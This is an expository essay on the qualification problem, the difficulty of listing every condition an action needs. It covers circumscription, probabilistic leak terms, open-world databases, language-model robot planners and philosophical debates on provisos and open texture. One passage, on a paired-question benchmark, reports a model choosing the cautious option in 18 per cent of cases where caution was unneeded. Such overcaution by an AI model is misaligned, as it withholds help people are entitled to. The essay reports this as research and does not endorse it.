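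The test needs some care, because an action that violates a constraint may either change other facts or be impossible. In Ginsberg and Smith's example, a living room has two ventilation ducts, one already blocked by a plant, and becomes stuffy if both are blocked. If a robot puts a chest on the free duct, the room becomes stuffy and the description "the room is not stuffy" is removed. Another constraint is that nothing can rest on a rounded object, so the robot fails if it tries to put the chest on the rounded bird cage. Ginsberg and Smith show that once somebody has specified which constraints can block which actions, checking an action that turns out to be possible takes essentially no longer than computing its result.

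This deals well with the effort of checking obstacles. But if nobody has mentioned glue, the robot goes ahead with the move, and so does a program that uses circumscription. The methods handle the obstacles somebody has thought of very differently, but they treat an obstacle nobody has thought of in almost the same way until it first causes a failure.

### Inference in puzzles, conjecture in life

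Circumscription lets a reasoner conclude that a boat is usable, but McCarthy acknowledged that this conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has "taken into account" all the relevant facts. He wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in a puzzle but is a rule of conjecture in life. The difference arises because a puzzle's author undertakes to mention any exceptions, and no one does so in life.

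In McCarthy's example, a customer orders a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even without having said that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that the top was a waste of money, a judge will reply that the customer should have said so. This convention is a rule about who has to speak up, so it would still work if most caged birds were penguins, although less efficiently. A database whose keepers agree to enter every positive fact relies on the same kind of rule. The builder and the database's users can draw conclusions from what is left unsaid because someone else was responsible for saying it.

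Nobody has that responsibility for a real river. Someone who finds no mention of a leak can conjecture that the boat is sound, and then either set off or look for further facts first. McCarthy allows a program to do either. But the conjecture is not evidence that the list of obstacles is complete, because circumscription produces it more easily from a poor list than from a good one. With three kinds of obstacle listed, the program had to establish five conditions before it could conclude that nothing prevented the move, whereas with none listed it could conclude this at once about every move.

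The case for acting on such conjectures is still strong, since a person who waited for proof that a boat trip would succeed would never set out. Acting on them works well when mistakes do little harm and are discovered in time. A robot that fails to lift a glued block loses a few seconds and can try another.

McCarthy gives a harder case in which someone wants to catch a train from a station on the far side of the tracks, and a train might be coming. It would be foolish to assume that there is no train and walk across. It would also be a mistake to conclude that there is one, because the traveller would then believe it was too late and give up. A sensible traveller takes the bridge because a train is possible. McCarthy admitted that circumscription does not deal with possibility directly and might not handle this case satisfactorily. It favours the assumption with the fewest obstacles, however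 serious the consequences of being wrong, and a traveller on the tracks may notice the train too late to change plans.

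## Covering what is not listed: probability and learned knowledge

The traveller who has to reach a station across the tracks can avoid both of McCarthy's mistakes by thinking in probabilities. If the chance of a train is 1 per cent, the traveller has no reason to conclude that one is coming and give up the journey. But 1 per cent is far too high a risk of being run over, and the bridge adds only two minutes, so the traveller takes the bridge. Probabilities can also cover obstacles that nobody has listed. So can a system that has learned from text or experience what usually matters, even if nobody wrote it down as a condition.

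### Summarising the exceptions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made an influential case for probability in the 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Nearly every everyday rule has exceptions, which are dangerous to ignore and may be too numerous to list, so Pearl proposed summarising them with probabilities. Similarly, someone who can't mark every mine in a minefield can still put up signs where the ground is most dangerous. If the rule "turning the key starts the car" has a probability of 0.97, the remaining 0.03 covers flat batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and every other possible failure without listing them.

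A driver who knows some of the obstacles can list those and summarise the rest. Suppose the tank is empty with probability 0.01, the battery is flat with probability 0.02 and the exhaust is blocked with probability 0.005. If these obstacles are independent, each is enough to stop the car and nothing else can stop it, the chance that the car starts is:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965

"Nothing else can stop it" is a completeness assumption. A leak term replaces it with a number, the probability that the action fails because of something the model leaves out. With a leak of 0.05, the chance that the car starts falls to:

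0.965 × 0.95 ≈ 0.917

The risk of failure has risen from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent, and the unlisted causes now contribute more than the three listed ones combined.

The leak has to be estimated separately from the list, because the same three obstacles are compatible with a leak of 0.001 or of 0.3. Suppose the driver has a record of 1,000 mornings on which the tank was full, the battery charged and the exhaust clear, and the car failed to start on 50 of them. That gives a leak of about 0.05. The method is attractive because it lets the driver estimate how often unlisted things go wrong without having to identify any of them. But it assumes that future mornings will be like the recorded ones. If the driver moves from Lisbon to the north of Norway, an empty tank will still stop the car, but the old leak may be much too low.

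### A bound for every absent fact

A leak represents all the unlisted causes with one number. *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) instead gives each absent fact a range of probabilities. The paper is about large databases that programs build by extracting facts from web pages. Since the programs are often unsure, each entry has a probability. In one of the paper's examples, the statement that Pitt and Jolie are a couple has a probability of 0.8. The usual interpretation of such a database gives every absent fact a probability of zero, which is Reiter's closed-world assumption in probabilistic form.

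Ceylan and colleagues object that a fact is often missing from a database only because a program discarded it for having too low a probability. In one such database, NELL, 99 per cent of the entries had a probability above 0.91. Keeping every fact is impractical. A table with a probability for every possible pair of siblings among 7 billion people would need 196 exabytes, which they put at about a hundred times Google's estimated storage. Giving missing facts a probability of zero also prevents learning, because under the ordinary rule for updating probabilities no evidence can raise it.

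An open-world probabilistic database consists of an ordinary probabilistic database P and a bound λ. A completion of P adds every absent fact with some probability between 0 and λ. The answer to a query is the interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any completion gives the query. If the query has no negation, setting the probability of every absent fact to 0 gives the lower end, and setting it to λ gives the upper end. For example, NELL gives probability zero to the true statement that the actor Robert Pattinson worked for the director Catherine Hardwicke. With λ at 0.3, the upper end is 0.51 for this statement and 0.82 for the weaker statement that Pattinson worked for some director.

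The same method can be applied to obstacles. Suppose 500 possible obstacles are absent from the database, all independent, and each has a probability of at most 0.01. The chance that at least one of them is present may then be as high as:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The lower end is 0, so the database implies almost nothing about whether the action will succeed. Small bounds add up quickly:

| Bound on each absent fact | 10 absent facts | 100 absent facts | 500 absent facts |
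|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.993 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.394 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 |

Keeping the total risk from 500 absent facts below 5 per cent requires grounds for believing that each has a probability of no more than about one in ten thousand. For facts from web pages, a natural choice of λ is the threshold below which the program discarded them. Obstacles that nobody has thought of have no such threshold, because no program has ever scored them.

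The calculation also depends on the number 500. Ceylan and colleagues assume that the facts concern a fixed, finite set of objects, and leave unknown objects for later work. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) covers the infinite case. If infinitely many independent facts share the same upper bound on their probability, and that bound is above zero, the upper bound on the probability that at least one is true is 1. It stays below 1 only if the bounds for the individual facts shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

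Limiting the total would make the intervals much narrower, and Ceylan and colleagues suggest doing so, for instance by capping the average probability of the absent facts. A driver who knows that unlisted causes stop the car on 5 per cent of mornings has such a limit. The useful information then comes from the driver's records, as it did for the leak.

### McCarthy's objections and the replies

McCarthy and Hayes accepted in 1969 that a reasoning program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They objected mainly because the information needed to choose the numbers is not usually available, so a system that required them could not express what people know. For example, a person may know that rowboats sometimes leak without knowing how often.

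They also thought it unclear how to give probabilities to sentences with "all" or "some" in a way that matches how convinced people are. For example, if each of the 500 obstacles has a probability of 0.01, the sentence "none of them is present" has a probability of only 0.007. Yet a driver who considers each obstacle very unlikely will usually feel confident that nothing is wrong with the car.

McCarthy added a different objection in 1980, in reply to the suggestion that the solver of the river puzzle could dismiss the bridge as improbable. He argued that the whole situation, with its missionaries and cannibals, cannot be regarded as having a probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. More importantly, he argued, people think of the normal crossing by boat before they consider bridges or sea monsters at all. They usually don't even introduce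 a sample space, the set of possible outcomes to which probabilities are assigned. A solver who has never thought of a sea monster has not assigned it any probability, even a low one.

Probabilists can reply that people often don't need exact numbers. Ceylan and colleagues calculate with bounds when some probabilities are not precisely known, and many decisions are the same for every value within those bounds. The traveller should take the bridge whether the chance of a train is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

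They can also reply that a sample space may be very coarse. The outcomes "the car starts", "it fails for a listed reason" and "it fails for some other reason only" cover every possibility, and the last includes causes that nobody has imagined. A frequency also gives some content to the seemingly empty condition "nothing else prevents it", for example that unlisted causes stopped this car on 50 mornings in 1,000.

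These replies seem right for anyone who wants to know how often an action will fail and has records of many similar attempts. They don't answer McCarthy's question about how a reasoner arrives at the normal picture. Given a leak of 0.05, a driver may allow an extra half hour, but the number gives no reason to look in the tailpipe unless somebody has already thought of it as a possible cause.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down as a condition

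A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, may be able to identify a blocked tailpipe as a reason a car won't start. People have written a great deal about cars that won't start, and a model trained on that text can often generate a list of things to check, even though no engineer gave it a list of preconditions.

Yan Ding and colleagues applied this idea to robots in *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022). Their system starts with a conventional planner, which has a written list of preconditions and effects for each action. Before each step, the system queries the language model GPT-3 about whether the action is suitable in the present situation, for example whether a robot should fill a dirty cup with water. If the answer is no, the system adds a precondition, here "the cup is not dirty", and plans again. If no plan is possible, it queries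 GPT-3 about whether another object, such as a bowl, could be used instead.

*Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version, reports a larger test. The researchers asked 112 people what might go wrong in 12 household tasks, such as serving water or setting a table, and got 1,085 usable answers. In simulation, the system completed 67.8 per cent of tasks, against 44.3 per cent for the planner alone. The system dealt with 36.9 per cent of the situations, while the planner alone dealt with none. The robot had no way to deal with some situations, such as a power cut.

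Unlike a real kitchen, the simulator gave the system each obstacle as a fact, such as "the glass is broken". This made the test easier, because the model only had to recognise that the fact mattered. Many of the 1,085 answers were similar, and the researchers grouped them into 12 to 24 distinct situations per task, 202 in all. People's first thoughts about what can go wrong evidently overlap a good deal, but there may be other problems that nobody mentioned.

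More recent experiments use stronger models than GPT-3, and several concern gaps that stop a planner from finding any plan. In tests on household tasks described in text, *EvoPlan* (2026) found that a standard planner, Fast Downward, solved all 59 tasks whose goals used terms from its action descriptions. It solved none of the 75 tasks in which the goals and action descriptions used different terms, such as "hot" and "heated".

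In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) removed the action of starting a microwave from a planner's description of a kitchen. The planner could not solve the task of heating soup. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet, given a general request to look for gaps, identified the missing action and wrote a plan that included it. In a second case, the planner fetched a beer in seven steps and left the fridge open because nothing in the goal required it to be closed. The model added an eighth step to close it.

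These are single cases, and in the microwave example there was a sign that something was missing, because the description still required the microwave to be on and no remaining action could turn it on. A missing precondition gives no such sign. If the description omits "the bowl is safe to microwave", the planner still finds a plan, and the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, therefore have a robot check the language model's output. The model (GPT-4.1) generates hypotheses about where things are, what they are like and what actions do. The planner treats each hypothesis as unknown until the robot has tested it. One robot had to defrost food for 40 seconds, and the hypothesis was that a button added 10 seconds. One press added only 5 seconds to the display, so the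 robot revised the hypothesis and set the right time. Another robot pressed a switch to turn off the living room light, went to the room, found the light still on, and tried the next switch.

The researchers compared six methods on eight tasks in five simulated houses, with three trials per house, and also tested a real robot on five tasks. Planners that treated the hypotheses as uncertain succeeded more often than planners that accepted them as facts. But the instruction has to name the missing concept. A robot asked to fetch "a zero-sugar drink" knows that sugar matters, but an instruction to start a car would not mention a potato in the tailpipe. The method also assumes that the model will produce a correct hypothesis within a limited number of attempts. The learned knowledge does not supply the leak either. Xiao and colleagues use only "true", "false" and "unknown" because, they say,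 such models do not yet give reliable probabilities for the knowledge they generate.

### Knowing a condition and using it

A robot can fail even when its model correctly identifies the relevant conditions. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) describes a system that, after a failed step, asks a language model which preconditions were unmet and tries to satisfy them. This worked for 14 per cent of the steps on which it was tried. The researchers examined 30 steps that still failed. The model had named the wrong preconditions in only four. In 16, the robot could not find an object it needed. In the other ten, the model had correctly identified what to do, but the action failed for no reason visible in the robot's description of the scene. The researchers suggest that the robot may have been standing in the wrong place, or that something missing from the description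 was in the way. If so, the model reasoned well from a description that left out the cause of the failure.

Robots can also learn preconditions by trying things. *CausGround* (2026) compares attempts at the same action in different circumstances and keeps as preconditions the factors that consistently go with success or failure. This could reveal a condition that nobody has written about, but only if the factor is in the robot's description of the world and varies across the trials. If every cup in the trials was dry, the robot will not learn that a wet one slips.

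Other researchers have tested whether language models apply conditions that are left unstated in a question. A well-known test question from February 2026 is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) connects this with McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem, because the question doesn't include where the car is. The example seems at least as close to the qualification problem, since having the car there is a condition for washing it.

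Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 tasks that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to make them look like calculation problems. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected 54.8 per cent of them. Another model, GLM-5.1, identified the problem but went ahead anyway in 44 per cent. When the researchers asked about the same facts without the distracting task, the models usually answered correctly. This looks like the difficulty Fodor described, in which a reasoner has a fact but does not use it. The scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, however, because the researchers kept the tasks that had made a model fail.

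A high score can mislead too. A model that always recommends the cautious option will get every question right in which caution is necessary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair the item is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and in the other version it is a lamp. They subtract the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when the condition is absent from the rate when it is present:

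S = P(cautious option | condition present) − P(cautious option | condition absent)

A model that ignores the condition scores 0, and one that tracks it perfectly scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.82 because it chose the cautious option in every case where the condition applied, but also in 18 per cent of cases where it did not. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest, at 0.876, slightly above the human raters' 0.867.

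### What passing a test of surprises can show

Suppose a household robot handles all 300 surprises it meets, none of which its action descriptions cover. This would be good evidence that its makers don't need to write down every precondition. If the robot failed on 1 per cent of such surprises, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of handling all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so its makers could also reasonably conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent.

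The claim applies to surprises chosen the same way as those in the test. Ding and colleagues got theirs by asking people what might go wrong, and how often people think of an obstacle doesn't match how often it happens. A broken glass comes to mind easily, but a slightly sticky cupboard door may be much more common. Passing might also depend on details of the test. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), one way of structuring the reasoning gave 100 per cent correct answers to the car-wash question in a 10-line prompt, but between 0 and 30 per cent in a 60-line one.

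A test written in advance is also limited to surprises that somebody thought of, even if they are new to the robot. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), for example, uses 205 scenarios with requirements that the user never states but that an AI system can discover by exploring. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent. A model that passed all 205 would have found every requirement that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had hidden, but the scenarios could not include any they had not thought of.

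Trials in real kitchens don't have this limitation, because they include obstacles that nobody has imagined. If the robot works in a random sample of the kitchens it is meant for, its makers can count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in the rest, even if they can't explain the failures. A robot with learned knowledge may fail much less often than one with a written list, but its makers still have to count failures to find out how much less often.

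## Why a list of conditions may not close

Whether anyone could list all the causes of a robot's failures is a separate question from how often it fails. People who think nobody could list them all have given several reasons, which support conclusions of different strengths.

There might be infinitely many conditions, although a finite description can still cover infinitely many cases. A stronger claim is that the conditions are not enumerable, meaning that no procedure could list exactly the relevant ones, however long it ran. The set of programs that run forever is not enumerable in this sense, as computer scientists have known since the 1930s. A list may also be complete without anyone being able to verify that it is, as the house buyer's list of five keys may have been.

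### Twenty conditions and a twenty-first

A list of conditions can be complete only relative to a vocabulary, the set of predicates used to describe them. Suppose a team describes every trip by a delivery robot with 20 yes/no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether the ground slopes. These conditions have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A program can list them all and check whether the team's data include at least one trip for each. If they do, the data are complete in this vocabulary.

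Then somebody notices that the robot behaves differently on gravel. Adding gravel as a 21st condition doubles the number of combinations to 2,097,152, because each old combination splits into one with gravel and one without. Each trip covers only one of the two, so data that cover every old combination must cover at least half of the new ones, but not necessarily more.

The team may, by luck, have covered more combinations than is guaranteed. If it has ten trips for each old combination and half of all trips are on gravel, it can expect to have covered about 99.9 per cent of the new combinations. If only one trip in a hundred is on gravel, it can expect to have covered about 55 per cent. With ten new conditions instead of one, the team is guaranteed to have covered only one combination in 1,024.

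McCarthy points out that the results of circumscription also depend on the vocabulary used to state the facts. One can describe toy blocks with the predicate "on", with "above", or by their heights and horizontal positions. If the program's only fact about "on" is that block A is on block B, circumscription implies that nothing is on A. But if the facts use heights and positions, with a rule that every block is somewhere, then block C could be on top of A, so the program can no longer conclude that A is clear.

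McCarthy compares choosing predicates to choosing a co-ordinate system in geography. The comparison fits the blocks but understates the problem with gravel. A map-maker who changes co-ordinates can still locate every town, whereas the team with 20 conditions had no way to describe gravel.

Vocabulary also affects what people can infer from the data they have. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". As Warren (2021) defines it, a thing is grue if it is either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green", which implies that unobserved emeralds are green, and "all emeralds are grue", which implies that they are blue.

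Goodman answered that people should rely on entrenched predicates, roughly those with a long history of use in predictions. Dorst (2014) objects in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. Another popular reply is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had looked at it, but would not have been grue. This seems right, but it relies on already knowing that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour.

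Fodor used the example of "fridgeons" to cast doubt on the law of inertia. A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem points out that a logician can express this effect concisely.

The fridgeon example also points to the best reply to the argument from vocabulary. If the team added "Fodor's fridge is on" as a 22nd condition, the number of combinations would double again, but the robot would drive exactly as before. A missing predicate matters only if it affects the outcome, and the arithmetic does not show that there is always another predicate that does. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) quotes Fodor's description of the problem as one of separating "kooky facts" from "computationally relevant ones".

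A good theory can sometimes separate relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. In Newton's mechanics, the planets' masses, positions and velocities determine their orbits if only their mutual gravity acts on them, so an astronomer can ignore their colours. Without such a theory, the team can compare trips that agree on all 20 conditions. If the robot succeeds on some and fails on others, either chance or an unlisted condition is responsible. If the outcome is always the same, the team has some evidence that its vocabulary is good enough for trips like these. The argument from vocabulary therefore shows that completeness is hard to verify, but it does not imply that there are infinitely many relevant conditions or that nobody could list them.

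### What the task settles

The obvious way to keep fridgeons off the list is to decide what the list is for. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) observe in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Neither is mistaken, because they are grouping for different purposes.

The philosopher Marc Lange applies this idea to scientific laws that have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes one of Lange's examples, a law about the number of species on an island:

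S = cAᶻ

Here S is the number of species in a group, A is the island's area, and c and z are constants for that group and those islands. If z is 0.25, an island 16 times as large should have twice as many species. The law can fail for animals farmed in crowded sheds, but biogeographers are not trying to explain farms, so they do not need to list the exception. Lange also allows scientists to leave out interference that is too rare or too slight to matter for their purposes. For example, economists do not have to add "unless a comet destroys all life" to the rule that prices fall when supply rises.

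Lange contrasts such laws with a runner's claim to be able to run a four-minute mile. After each failure the runner adds another exception, such as "except on this track". The runner has claimed nothing, because no shared purpose determined beforehand which exceptions were acceptable.

This is a good reason to ignore sea monsters, but a purpose mainly determines which outcomes count as failures, not what can cause them. Someone who only wants to cross a river still has to think about leaks, oars and fog, and whether fog is common enough to matter depends on the river. Rare causes can matter too. Although an economist can ignore the comet, a bridge engineer can't ignore a flood that comes once in a century.

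People who disagree about whether a list is good enough for its purpose can agree on an acceptable rate of failure from unlisted causes and then keep records, as the driver did to estimate the leak. They can use the records to settle their disagreement without establishing whether the list is complete.

### When the list was right last year

A list can be complete when someone closes it and become incomplete later. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, so a form needed only one space for the biological mother. Medicine has since made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child, so the same form now needs a second space.

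In other cases the missing item existed all along. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, recalls that astronomers before 1846 could not account for the orbit of Uranus because they did not know about Neptune. They already had the word "planet" and knew how planets attract one another. The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen faced a harder case when a photographic plate blackened inside a closed desk drawer. The cause was a kind of radiation that physicists did not yet recognise, so anyone who had earlier listed everything that could spoil a plate would have had no word for it. Sometimes scientists also abandon the terms in which a list was written. A careful eighteenth-century list of influences on heat might have included whatever affects the flow of caloric, a fluid that does not exist.

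General conditions handle new inventions and discoveries much better than lists of names. "The exhaust is clear" covers objects that nobody has invented yet, and "no other body attracts Uranus" covered Neptune before anyone had seen it. Röntgen's plate is better evidence against lists, because even a sensible general condition such as "no light reaches the plate" was too narrow. But "no radiation reaches the plate" would have been broad enough, so the example does not show that every general condition must fail.

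How long a list will last depends on how fast its subject changes and on whether anyone controls the changes. If a pump's list of faults has needed no additions for 20 years, it will probably still be adequate next year. But nobody can verify today that it will be complete in 50 years, even if only a dozen faults are possible now and all of them are on the list.

### Complete or easy to check

The broader a condition is, the harder it usually is to check before acting.

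| Condition for starting a car | Obstacles it leaves out | How to check it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| There is no potato in the tailpipe | Socks, flat batteries and many others | Look for a potato |
| The exhaust is clear | Flat batteries, empty tanks and many others | Inspect the whole exhaust |
| Every part of the car works | Empty tanks, lost keys and others | Test every part, using a list of parts |
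| Nothing prevents the car from starting | None | No single method |

The condition "nothing prevents the car from starting" is complete because any obstacle makes it false. But to check it item by item, a driver needs the list of obstacles it was meant to replace. The driver can also turn the key. If the engine starts, nothing prevented it, but by then it is too late to use that information in planning.

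McCarthy thought conditions like this were still worth having. "A boat can be used unless something prevents it" at least suggests planning to use the boat. He also wanted a program to be able to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a thing it could reason about, so that it could ask whether the lack of oars was the only thing wrong. Asking this wouldn't identify a leak, but it would give the program a reason to look for one.

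A check can sometimes be both complete and easy. To find out whether a pipe leaks, a plumber can seal it, pump it up and watch a pressure gauge, without listing every joint, crack and pinhole through which water might escape. If the pressure holds for an hour, any leak is too small for the gauge to register, whatever its cause.

This works because every leak has the same effect, a loss of pressure. The obstacles to starting a car have no common effect except that the car doesn't start, so there is nothing similar to measure beforehand. Verifying a broad condition therefore depends on finding a common effect, which people have to look for case by case. The number of obstacles matters little, since a pipe that could leak in infinitely many places can still be tested.

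### Hempel's provisos

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found a similar difficulty in physics. Suppose that iron filings cling to a metal bar, and a physicist infers that the bar is a magnet. The physicist then uses the theory of magnetism to predict that if someone breaks the bar in two and hangs the pieces close together on long threads, they will swing into a straight line. A strong air current or another magnetic field would spoil the prediction, and the theory does not rule out either.

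The prediction therefore needs what Hempel calls a proviso, an assumption that nothing affects the outcome except the factors taken into account. Hempel describes provisos as assumptions of completeness. The factors must include everything that affects the magnets, known or not, so using all the available evidence is not enough.

Hempel argues that probability could not make provisos unnecessary. The theory of magnetism contains nothing about how often air currents disturb hanging magnets, so it cannot supply the probability that the prediction will succeed. This is true, but the objection does not apply to the driver's leak term, which came from records of mornings rather than a theory of cars.

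In Newton's mechanics, an astronomer can state the proviso for two stars that orbit each other in one line: the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. Hempel accepts this but points out that anyone who works out the total force must assume that no influence is missing. The theory of gravitation describes one kind of force and does not specify what other kinds exist. When a prediction fails, physicists look for magnetic or frictional forces, not diabolic ones. Hempel thinks they could not check for diabolic forces, since no accepted theory describes when or how such forces act.

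A dispute about electric charge shows how long the search for a missing factor can go on. Robert Millikan measured the charges on small oil drops and reported that they were always whole multiples of one minimum charge. Felix Ehrenhaft, in similar experiments, found much smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust might have settled on the drops, that some of their oil might have evaporated or that a battery might have run down. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still found smaller charges, which nobody ever fully explained. Physicists never completed the list of possible disturbances, but they eventually sided with Millikan because others could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's results, while Millikan's ideas worked in very different applications.

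Hempel's proviso has the same form as McCarthy's "nothing prevents it", and each stands in for a list the reasoner does not have. Neither seems to have taken the idea from the other. Hempel's article grew out of a paper read at Pittsburgh in November 1980, the year McCarthy published *Circumscription*, and it does not cite McCarthy.

McCarthy and Hempel also worried about different things. McCarthy wanted a program to use a boat without needing an impractically long list of conditions, though most of those conditions are easy to put into words. Hempel worried that a theory may lack the words for the missing factor, so a longer list in the same vocabulary would not help. Hempel's provisos are therefore better support than McCarthy's boat stories for the claim that nobody can verify completeness. They do not show that there are infinitely many factors, and any one experiment may have only two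 or three.

### Other things being equal

Philosophers discuss similar clauses in the laws of biology, psychology and economics under the Latin name "ceteris paribus", other things being equal. Physics has examples too. Lange (1993) gives the law of thermal expansion, under which a metal bar of length L₀ changes length in proportion to the change in its temperature:

ΔL = k L₀ ΔT

A steel bar one metre long should grow by about 0.6 millimetres if it warms by 50 degrees, but it may not if somebody is hammering one end inwards. A law that such a bar always grows by this amount is therefore false. Adding "unless something interferes" covers the exceptions but may make the law trivial, because any failure can count as interference, which again leaves people little to check.

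Some philosophers have concluded that nobody could write out all the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "birds can fly" and argues that the factors that may stop a bird from flying are potentially infinite, so any finite list will leave some out. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some writers thought an exact statement of such a regularity would have to be infinitely long.

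A large number of factors doesn't make the list of conditions impossible to complete, since a general condition such as "the exhaust is clear" can exclude any number of them. To show that nobody can complete the law about birds, one would have to show that no finite set of general conditions, in any vocabulary, is enough.

In 1961 the philosophers Canfield and Lehrer argued that attempts to eliminate the clause by defining it lead to an infinite regress. Their example was a thread that breaks if it carries too heavy a weight, unless a magnet holds the weight up. One can add the condition that there is no magnet, but then something else might hold the weight up. A condition on the total force would stop the regress for the thread, but it would rely on one of Hempel's provisos.

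Fodor thought that another science could often supply the missing conditions. A psychologist may be unable to explain in psychological terms why a thirsty person leaves a glass of water untouched, while a neurologist can explain it easily. If so, using another science's vocabulary may make it possible to complete a list that nobody could complete otherwise.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey asked for less than a complete list of conditions. On their view, someone who states a law with an "other things being equal" clause promises to explain every exception by some independent factor. But this promise is too easy to keep. John Earman and John Roberts gave the example "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, so the promise is kept even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting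 electricity. Similarly, an engineer who can explain every failure afterwards may have started with a very poor list.

"Other things being equal" can also mean that the other factors, present or absent, stay the same. Researchers can test such a claim without listing those factors. They randomly divide a group of patients in half, give one half a drug and compare the two. Apart from chance differences, the halves will be alike in every other respect, including respects nobody has thought of. The trial can show that the drug lowers blood pressure on average in patients like these. But the qualification problem concerns the next attempt, and the trial cannot show that nothing will stop the drug from working for the next patient.

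### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann's 1945 argument concerns the words people use to state conditions. A word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. In an example that Shapiro and Roberts quote, a cat grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nobody has had to decide whether such a creature would be a cat. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "tall" precise by choosing a height, but they can't settle cases they haven't thought of.

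Waismann's conclusion is very close to the open-world argument. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, he writes that "we cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which such words are to be used. He infers from this that we cannot foresee all the circumstances in which a statement is true.

The qualification problem is different from open texture, because it would arise even if every word were precise. A person can know exactly what a boat is and still forget to list the oars. A complete list can also contain words with open texture. "The hull is sound" may be on the list even though nobody has decided whether a hull that repairs its own holes is sound during the repair.

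Many philosophers think scientific words are exempt. Waismann imagined a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. These philosophers can reply that if gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, the number of protons settles whether this metal is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics behind this reply but point out that it works only for worlds sufficiently like ours.

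*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate what words mean from what people can know. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) argues that the gaps are a feature of concepts themselves, not only a result of conditions that might arise in future. If so, even knowing everything that will ever happen would not give anyone an exhaustive definition.

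People can still deal with a gap when they reach it. Once one woman could carry a child conceived from another woman's egg, speakers began to distinguish biological from gestational mothers. The new terms may have gaps too, but Waismann expects them only because strange things might happen. That possibility may be enough to show that nobody can conclusively verify "there is a cat next door", but it is a poor reason to think that someone who has inspected a rowboat has missed something that will sink it.

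## From lists of conditions to training data

Two papers on automated driving make arguments very similar to Reiter's and McCarthy's but cite neither of them. In one, Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody can describe an open context completely. Their ten references include no work on logic, and they name the safety researchers Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson as strong influences. They seem to have reached a conclusion like McCarthy's independently, through ideas from system safety.

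The other paper, *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), applies the open-world assumption itself to traffic. It builds an ontology, here a set of logical sentences about the things in traffic and how they are related. In its version of the assumption, if an ontology O does not entail a sentence α, it does not follow that O entails ¬α. For example, a car's cameras may fail to detect a person in a strange carnival costume. The ontology then doesn't entail that there is a person in the scene, but a program that reasons from it will not conclude that no person is there, as it would under the closed-world assumption.

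Westhofen and colleagues state the assumption without citing a source for it. But they do cite *The Description Logic Handbook*, which covers the family of logics usually used to write ontologies, and Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Description logics come from the same field of research as Reiter's work, so these citations link that field to road safety, though through reference books. Westhofen and colleagues also cite Poddey and colleagues on open contexts, so their paper draws on both traditions.

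### How "closed world" changed its meaning

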